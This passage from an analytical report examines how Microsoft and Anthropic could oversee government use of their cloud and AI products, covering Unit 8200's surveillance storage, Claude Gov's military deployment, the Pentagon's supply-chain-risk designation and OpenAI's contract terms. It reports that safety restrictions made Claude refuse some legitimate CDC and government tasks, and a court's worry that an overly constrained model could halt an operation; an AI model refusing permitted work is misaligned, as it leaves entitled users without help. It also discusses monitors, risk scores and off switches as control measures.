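If 8,000 terabytes left between 7 and 15 August, the average speed was more than 90 gigabits a second. Microsoft could have noticed such a transfer from usage metadata alone. It could then have slowed the transfer, without locking the ministry out of its files, by declining to raise the limits for a few weeks. But that would have kept the recordings on servers where Microsoft's own rules prohibited them. Other customers, such as banks and hospitals, would also worry about a cloud company that held on to data because of a newspaper article.

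The Israeli military said it had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access*. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that there had been "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The military had reason to play down the effect. But if it kept the recordings and found another supplier, it could continue much as before.

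Critics also objected that Microsoft had done too little. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee protests, said the company had disabled a few services for one unit and left most of its contract with the military intact. The Associated Press asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not answer, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the decision an important first step. Human Rights Watch and five other groups urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses.

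Globes reported that Microsoft's head office went on to examine how other Israeli units used its services. By May 2026 defence computing units had reportedly moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, whose contracts are believed to make it hard for them to cancel services to the Israeli government. The military may therefore now rely on suppliers with much less power to object than Microsoft had. Microsoft ended its own part in the storage, as Mobileye ended its work on Tesla's later systems, but there is no good evidence that either withdrawal made anyone safer.

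### A company's veto over a government

Microsoft's decision also raises the question of who should control a state's surveillance. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argues that outside checks are badly needed because courts tend to defer to governments on national security. Unit 8200 also had a strong incentive to expand its surveillance after failing to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. If no official body will limit such surveillance, a company that supplies the infrastructure can still refuse to support it.

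Berger also warns that a company might use this power to end a lawful programme that protects people. It is also unclear where a company's objections should stop. If Microsoft will not store the recordings, should it also stop an intelligence officer from listing them in Excel? Security agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Berger wants companies to publish clear policies in advance, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions.

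Microsoft had a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because its standard terms, which applied to every customer, already banned mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company had followed this principle around the world for more than two decades. But Microsoft has not published the evidence or named the services it disabled, so outsiders cannot check how well it applied the rule here. Those outsiders include the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded and the Israelis the unit says it was protecting.

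### What Microsoft changed in June 2026

Microsoft published its final summary in June 2026. Covington's findings had not changed since September. Most of the five-page summary describes Microsoft's human rights programme and what the company would do next in five areas.

Microsoft is changing how it reviews national security work before signing a contract. Such a review might have helped in 2021, when Unit 8200 proposed moving most of its data to Azure. A reviewer outside sales could have asked what the data was and advised against the deal if the unit would not say. The summary does not state what answers a customer must give or who can refuse a contract.

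Microsoft will also examine how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from some governments outside the United States. These employees may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden by law to tell head office. Microsoft says it will continue to obey clearance laws, so better guidance will not allow them to share this information. But the company could turn down projects if nobody is allowed to answer its questions about them.

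The third change is the most relevant to repurposing. Microsoft will periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, and how it applies them, when there is new information such as "evolving scope of work or intervening events". It is also reconsidering what should trigger extra checks in war zones. The Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products rose steeply after the attack of 7 October 2023. A check then would have come about 22 months before the Guardian's report. But Microsoft does not say how often it will hold these reviews or how large a change would prompt one.

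The other two measures concern employees. Microsoft promised more guidance on what its policies mean in practice and when to raise a question. It has added a section called Trusted Technology Review to its internal reporting website, where staff can report suspected misuse anonymously. The company's ban on retaliation covers these reports. Smith had announced the new section in a November 2025 message to staff, which GeekWire published in full.

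The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticised the summary because the investigators had never examined the content of the data, and noted that it did not mention the departures at Microsoft Israel. Before the summary appeared, the digital rights group EFF had praised Microsoft for responding to the evidence but asked it to disclose its full findings and say which services it had suspended. The summary does not name those services or explain why the first review found nothing. Outsiders would need that explanation to judge whether the new measures will work.

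In December 2025 some shareholders sought a broader assessment, proposing that Microsoft report on how well it prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. The board replied that Microsoft already had a robust programme and outside evaluations of it, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). The proposal failed with 26.34% of the vote, as PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* records. Investors prepared a similar proposal for 2026, according to the campaign group IPJC (2026).

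### Depending on journalists and employees

Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its promises to customers. That was true of the intelligence officers, who knew what the recordings were for. But much of what Microsoft needed was already in its own files or known to its own staff, since the leaked documents came from the company and some of the sources worked there.

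Relying on outsiders spares other customers from monitoring. People who work for the customer can also explain what the data is for, which might not be clear even from reading all of it.

But discovery by journalists is slow. The unit reportedly began storing calls on Azure in 2022, about three years before the story appeared. Publication also warns the customer, who may move the evidence before the supplier acts. And journalists can investigate only a few companies, so they are far more likely to look into a famous intelligence unit than a small clinic that has stopped having doctors check its prescriptions.

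Employees who speak up may suffer for it. By September 2025, more than a dozen Microsoft employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over the war. Filing a confidential report is different from joining a protest, but employees considering the new reporting channel may not be sure that Microsoft will see it that way.

In December 2026 two campaign groups raised a new case, asking the Dutch data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Records from Microsoft whistleblowers reportedly show that servers in the Netherlands handle some of the app's security and login functions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The Israeli unit that runs the app says it follows national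 privacy rules. Microsoft said it would investigate and answer regulators' questions, and that "for data protection reasons" it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud.

A supplier that takes this position can still make better use of tips from outsiders. After the Associated Press published its report in February 2025, Microsoft could have listed the subscriptions tied to Unit 8200, checked how much data each one stored and where, and searched its staff's messages for mentions of phone calls. It could have done this without opening any recordings, and it might have found by spring what it announced in September. An AI developer could do the same with a credible tip about a partner if it keeps good records of what the partner said it was building and assigns someone to follow up.

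## Claude in US military systems

Because Microsoft ran the servers that Unit 8200 used, it could search its own billing records and emails and switch services off. Anthropic can do much less about the US military's use of its model Claude, because the military and its contractors run the model on systems that Anthropic cannot access.

The fullest public account of this arrangement comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over how the military could use Claude. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found the designation unlawful on 27 August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply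 chain risk* (2026). The California court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what the two sides agreed had happened.

Much of the technical detail comes from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government had accused Anthropic of being able to sabotage military systems, so the company stood to benefit from appearing powerless over them. But the department, which knows those systems and had strong reason to contradict Ramasamy, offered no evidence that he was wrong.

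### Through Palantir to the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That year Anthropic formed a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, to offer Claude to the defence department. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products* (Mathews, 2026) describes Palantir as the main channel through which the department has used Claude. Karp told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." Palantir built Claude into its own software, so it was both a partner and a reseller.

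In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers, through its partners' platforms. Anthropic trained these models to work with classified material, which the commercial versions may refuse to handle. Other defence contractors sell the government products that contain Claude or that they made with it. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

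Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the military uses Claude for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance. The department and the cloud companies also test each new model Anthropic supplies before approving it for operations, partly with prompts that imitate the work the model will do. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback.

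Such testing can show whether Claude does a planned task well. It offers less protection if a unit later gives an approved model a new task, because the testers may not have anticipated it.

### A looser policy with two bans

Anthropic says it has never supplied a model without a usage policy. The policy for the department's partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (attacks on computer systems). But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

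There were good reasons for loosening the policy, since safeguards designed for the general public can hinder a public body's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. An intelligence agency would run into such safeguards far more often.

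In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. According to Anthropic's legal complaint, the department had previously accepted these conditions.

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, by which he means weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. But he called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Anthropic had offered to work with the department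 to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

A developer is well placed to argue about its system's reliability, as Mobileye was when it explained which collisions its braking could prevent. In an email to the department in January 2026, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. But the department also tests the models, and it knows far more about weapons. If it found that Claude made fewer mistakes than soldiers at some narrow task, such as shooting down incoming drones, the argument from reliability would no longer support a ban on using Claude for it. Amodei did not specify in his statement how reliable a model would have to be.

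Anthropic's case against mass surveillance rested more on values. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, and can do this for huge numbers of people. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. Anthropic also told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

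That last point is about how the model behaves, but the rest is about what the law should allow. Anthropic knows what its model can do with a million purchased records, but it has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. It can still decline to help, as any company can decline work it thinks is wrong. Its ban was narrower than Microsoft's, which covered mass surveillance of civilians in any country, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

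Neither ban has a clear boundary. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official complained of a considerable grey area and said the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic. People who accept both bans could disagree, for example, about whether they allow an officer to approve an area and a time and leave a drone to choose its targets within them. They could also disagree about whether an analyst may search the records of 5,000 Americans who had phoned a foreign embassy.

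### What Anthropic could see and change

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that looks for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to agree to its usage policy. Claude Gov has some of this protection, but Anthropic has much less control over it.

| | Commercial Claude, through Anthropic's own API | Claude Gov on military systems |
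|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Give prompts a risk score but cannot intervene |
| Who can see the results | Anthropic | Not Anthropic |
| Can Anthropic read prompts? | In some cases, such as after an automated flag | No |
| Can Anthropic change or stop the model? | Yes | No |
| Usage policy | Standard | Fewer restrictions, with the two bans |

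Once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement for the department to install. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court, says that in practice the company can influence the military's use of its models only before deployment.

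The California court therefore describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Both bans were soft constraints, to use the accident investigators' term for Tesla's Autopilot. Anthropic could try to train a model to refuse forbidden work, but this would only partly help, because a model that ranks a list of targets cannot detect whether an officer will study the list or a machine will act on it.

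For the same reason, Anthropic could not have told from the prompts alone whether a person made the final decision, just as a developer could not have told with Doctronic's prescriptions. Surveillance might be easier to spot, because thousands of similar questions about different Americans would form a pattern.

Anthropic says that only the department can grant access to any of its engineers with security clearance who work on a deployed model, and that the department oversees their work. These engineers could notice a forbidden use, but secrecy rules might prevent them from telling their managers, as the rules might for Microsoft's cleared employees.

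The department has good reasons to stop a supplier from monitoring or disabling its systems. If prompts sent during a raid leaked, they could reveal where troops are and what they know. An off switch would be worse, because an enemy who stole it could disable the system in battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a March 2026 memo that the company itself might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The department later stopped relying on that claim in court, but the danger would have been real if Anthropic had kept an off switch.

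Anthropic could still have learned about some uses if the department had asked it for permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. The court understood this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted to approve operations and says it proposed contract language disclaiming any such power.

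A crew with seconds to stop a missile has no time to make a phone call. But Anthropic and the military could agree months ahead on an exception for a particular weapon in particular conditions. Anthropic would then know about the new use and could say where it expected the model to fail, and the military would not have to call anyone during a battle.

### The question to Palantir

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as to prepare for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). Axios could not establish what Claude had done, but the military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. No Americans died, while Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel were killed.

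According to the senior official who spoke to Axios, an Anthropic executive then contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude. The official said the question implied that Anthropic might disapprove because people had been shot. Mathews reports that Michael later alleged Palantir had told the Pentagon about the question.

Anthropic denied this account. It said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the department, and had not discussed it with Palantir or any other partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Given that exception, both sides may have been describing the same conversation. An engineer's question about how the model performed last week, for example, might sound curious to one listener and disapproving to another.

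The court's order seems to discuss the same episode, though it names neither Palantir nor the raid. It describes an incident in which, according to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, in a comment to a company that supplies the department with operational software. The court noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else.

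Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in that situation. Michael wrote in his own memo that the use was "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with the main contractor. So even if the officials' account is accurate, Anthropic had asked about a permitted use and then accepted it.

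A developer that cannot see prompts has few ways to learn how a customer is using its model, and asking is one of the mildest. But the official told Axios that the question had caused "real concerns across the Department of War" and that the Pentagon would reconsider its partnership with Anthropic. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to ask. As a reseller that depends heavily on the Pentagon, Palantir has reason to side with it when a developer asks awkward questions.

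The officials' concern had some basis. The use of a particular system in a secret raid may itself be secret, and a commander who hears that a supplier has doubts may worry about the next operation. An informal question between two executives was a poor way to raise the matter. Anthropic and the department could have named a contact on each side with the right clearance and agreed in advance what the company could ask and when it would get an answer.

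### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours using an AI platform that ran Claude, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has publicly established that Claude had any part in the strike on the school.

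In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

The cause also remains unsettled. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

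Amodei did not know what Claude had done, so he could judge whether the military had followed the policy only by how it is supposed to choose targets. As he describes it, the ban on autonomous warfare requires only that a person make the decision, even if that person lacks the time or information to make it well.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. This does not show that anyone rushed, because many officers may have worked at once on targets that others had prepared long before. But if an officer had approved a strike after looking at the screen for ten seconds, a human would still have made the final decision. Anthropic would have had no way of finding out, and on Amodei's reading the approval would not have been a violation.

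Anthropic would need such information even if nobody had broken a rule. A developer that learns its model has treated an old report as current can try to correct the fault in the next version and warn other customers who use the model for similar work. Anthropic could not tell from its own records whether the Minab strike had involved such an error.

### Whether an uncheckable limit is worth having

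In February 2026, Anthropic told Axios that it worked closely with its partners to ensure they followed its usage policies. A source familiar with the discussions said the company was confident the military had complied in every case. Two months later, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not directly see how the military was using its models. If both statements are true, the company's confidence must have rested largely on what the department and its contractors chose to tell it.

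That looks like a weak basis for a promise to the public. If a military unit used Claude to watch Americans on a large scale, the people who knew would work for the department or its contractors and could face prosecution for revealing secrets. The Americans being watched might never find out. A written ban could also reassure people who would otherwise have demanded a law or an inspector.

The best reply is that people often keep to contracts even when nobody is watching. Most tenants obey a ban on subletting, for example, without a landlord's camera in the flat. The department employs lawyers and contracting officers to read its suppliers' terms. An officer who proposed a forbidden use would need colleagues, and probably a contractor, to go along with it, and an honest organisation will often drop the proposal at that point.

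The department also spent months trying to remove the limits, which suggests it thought they mattered. A customer that planned to ignore the bans could have agreed to them. Anthropic defended itself with a similar argument, telling the appeals court that a real saboteur would have accepted the department's terms without complaint.

This does not prove that the department wanted to do either of the forbidden things. Karp told Mathews that it was not using AI for mass surveillance of US citizens and, as far as he knew, had no plans to. The department may have objected to a supplier setting limits at all, or to the grey areas. But a customer would bother to raise those objections, too, only if it expected to obey the terms.

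A written limit is also useful after a breach. If a leak, a lawsuit or an investigation by Congress revealed a forbidden use, the contract would show that Anthropic had not agreed to it. Anthropic could then end the agreement and refuse to supply its next model. The department could keep running its existing copy, but it would fall behind as other models improved. In February 2026 Claude was the only leading model available on the military's classified systems, and the official who criticised Anthropic conceded that it would be hard to replace quickly. If Anthropic had learned of a breach, it would therefore have had some power to punish it.

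This reply works better for a company's reputation than for the people a breach would harm. They are not parties to the contract, and a later finding of fault would not undo an airstrike. A court might also be unable to decide who was to blame if the evidence was classified. The contractual ban is worth having, but it depends on the customer being honest when it has the most to gain from breaking the ban.

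The department could make compliance with the limits easier to check without showing Anthropic any prompts. Its systems already record risk scores. Someone with clearance who does not work for the units using Claude, such as the department's inspector general, could examine the highest-scoring prompts each quarter and tell Anthropic only whether any involved a forbidden use. The scores might need new categories, since a score designed to detect requests for malware, for example, would not detect surveillance of Americans.

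An inspector would also need a record of who approved each strike, when, and how long they had the evidence before approving it. An inspector general is part of the department, so the public might reasonably want the relevant congressional committees to see the results too. Anthropic would receive a short answer every quarter, too late to interfere with any operation but soon enough to inform its decision about supplying the next model.

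## The Pentagon's response to Anthropic, and what other developers agreed

Anthropic could not monitor or switch off the copies of Claude that the US military was running. Its only control was a contract that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop both bans. When Anthropic refused, the department shut it out of military work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to supply the military on terms closer to what the department wanted.

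### The demand for all lawful uses

On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause prevents a developer from forbidding any use the law allows. For example, the developer could not stop the military from using its AI to analyse location records the government had legally bought.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that the department had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over it.

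He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's contractors or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies the country needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the military to use and too important for it to lose.

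Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

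The department completed the formal designation on 3 March and gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By then the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were already dropping Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. Anthropic told the court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026. The court suspended most of the measures on 26 March, before anyone could test that forecast.

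### The government's case

The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, cut the department's budget or change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. Even people who like Anthropic's two bans might object to how another company used the same power. It could, for example, forbid the military to defend a particular ally because the company sells products to that ally's enemy.

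A majority of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a version of this argument. The judges wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks of military AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The government also argued that Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government's lawyers dropped that claim and argued instead that the company could secretly build its own moral and political judgements into a future version.

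The military's tests might not reveal the rare situation in which a new version refuses an order. The military also can't avoid the problem by keeping its current version forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's remark that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

This could happen without any sabotage by Anthropic, because ordinary safety training can lead a model to refuse a legitimate task. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of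 Anthropic* (2026).

By Michael's account, the department would have to phone Anthropic to get an exception to a ban, and the government objected to this too. Even if the company always answered at once, it would be deciding whether a crew could use a weapon. Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto".

Vague limits can also affect operations they do not forbid. An officer who is unsure whether a plan breaks the supplier's policy may ask a lawyer first or do without the tool. If the military had five suppliers with different policies, its planners would have to keep track of what each one allowed. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, stresses this uncertainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

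### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that it had asked for contract terms, not for a role in military decisions. The department had worked under both bans for about two years without identifying the company as a supply-chain risk. Amodei said in his February statement that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it decided to change suppliers. This offer is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic was exercising a private veto. As long as the department could buy from another supplier, Anthropic's refusal would have limited only its own sales, and elected officials would still have decided what the military did.

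That answer depends on another supplier being available, and in February 2026 Anthropic's was the only leading model on the military's classified systems. But Anthropic was offering an orderly transition, not an immediate withdrawal, and Hegseth said the department had many other vendors to choose from.

Anthropic's position on exceptions was weaker. Under a flat ban, an officer at least knows the answer in advance. An offer to consider exceptions by phone gives the supplier a say in the middle of an operation, even though it sounds more generous. The department had reason to reject that arrangement, though not to call the company a saboteur.

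### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Congress passed the first, section 3252, in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers could tamper with military computers. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers government purchases of information technology more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a decision under the 2018 law.

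| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do to a system? | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
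| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, afterwards was soon enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have provided the assessment, not the official negotiating the contract. The department also produced no evidence that it had seriously considered milder measures.

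The government's other actions made it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models and that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

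Government lawyers argued that the department would have punished Anthropic the same way if it had refused in private. Hegseth did tie his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei's public statement. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and Lin found no sign that officials had worried about a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth also attacked the company's politics and "arrogance" when they announced the punishment.

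Anthropic refused the term and criticised it at the same time, so it is difficult to say which provoked the government more. The refusal alone cannot easily explain why the punishment extended to the Treasury, which has no missiles for Claude to disrupt. Lin emphasised that the department could still choose another supplier, so she was objecting to the punishment rather than the loss of a customer.

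The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. As a result, MeriTalk reported, contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

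In September Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in ruling for the government. The result depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and the refusal denies the department a function it wants. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

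The majority also thought that Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of it. It found that he acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, so he had not punished the company for its opinions. The majority held that any mistake in failing to warn Anthropic beforehand was harmless, because the company was later able to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind.

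Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the two courts differed over why the government had acted and whether it could act before hearing Anthropic's side.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that the 2018 law did not cover Anthropic either. In the statute, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. From the rest of the list and the law's history, she concluded that Congress had meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had told the department openly what it would not allow. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition.

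Henderson also warned that if the department can treat an honest contractual limit as a security threat, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 instead of repeating "adversary" from the 2010 law. But under the majority's reading of "manipulate", Anthropic would be manipulating Claude by training it not to help make biological weapons, and other leading developers would be manipulating their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests. The department would still have to decide that excluding a company was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the majority gave it wide discretion on both.

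CCIA, a technology trade association, argues that the ruling turns a defence against malicious cyber spying into a way to pressure ordinary contractors. The association supported Anthropic in court and represents companies that could face the same treatment. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements suggest it had other threats in mind.

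On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

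### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes but bars them from carrying out mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or automatically making high-stakes decisions, such as giving citizens a "social credit" score.

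OpenAI said it would supply its models only through the cloud, so the military could not install them on a drone. It also said it would keep control of its safety software and keep OpenAI engineers with security clearance involved in the work. These arrangements would give OpenAI more contact with the military's use of its models than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

In the wording OpenAI published, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applied only where the law or the department's policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the department could not loosen the limit by relaxing those rules later.

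Critics also pointed out that much surveillance is legal. In early March OpenAI announced extra contract wording against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It said intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its models without a separate change to the contract. Purchased data had been one of Amodei's main worries, so on this point OpenAI's revised terms came close to what Anthropic had wanted.

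Amodei attacked the original deal in a memo to Anthropic's employees, which the technology news site The Information published on 4 March. He called the agreed safety layer "safety theater", and said that much of what OpenAI and the department were telling the public was "just straight up lies". He later apologised for the memo's tone. The government cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Lin noted that nothing suggested officials had known about it when they made the designation.

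OpenAI argued in its defence that several kinds of protection work better together than a usage policy alone. It said it could run and update classifiers, and that its engineers might notice a forbidden use. OpenAI also said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to other developers, and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

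OpenAI's classifiers might well detect thousands of searches about different Americans, which Anthropic could not have seen. They would do less to enforce the limit on weapons, because a classifier is no better than the model at telling whether an officer has studied a list of targets. OpenAI's engineers might be able to tell, but only if the department lets them see that part of the operation.

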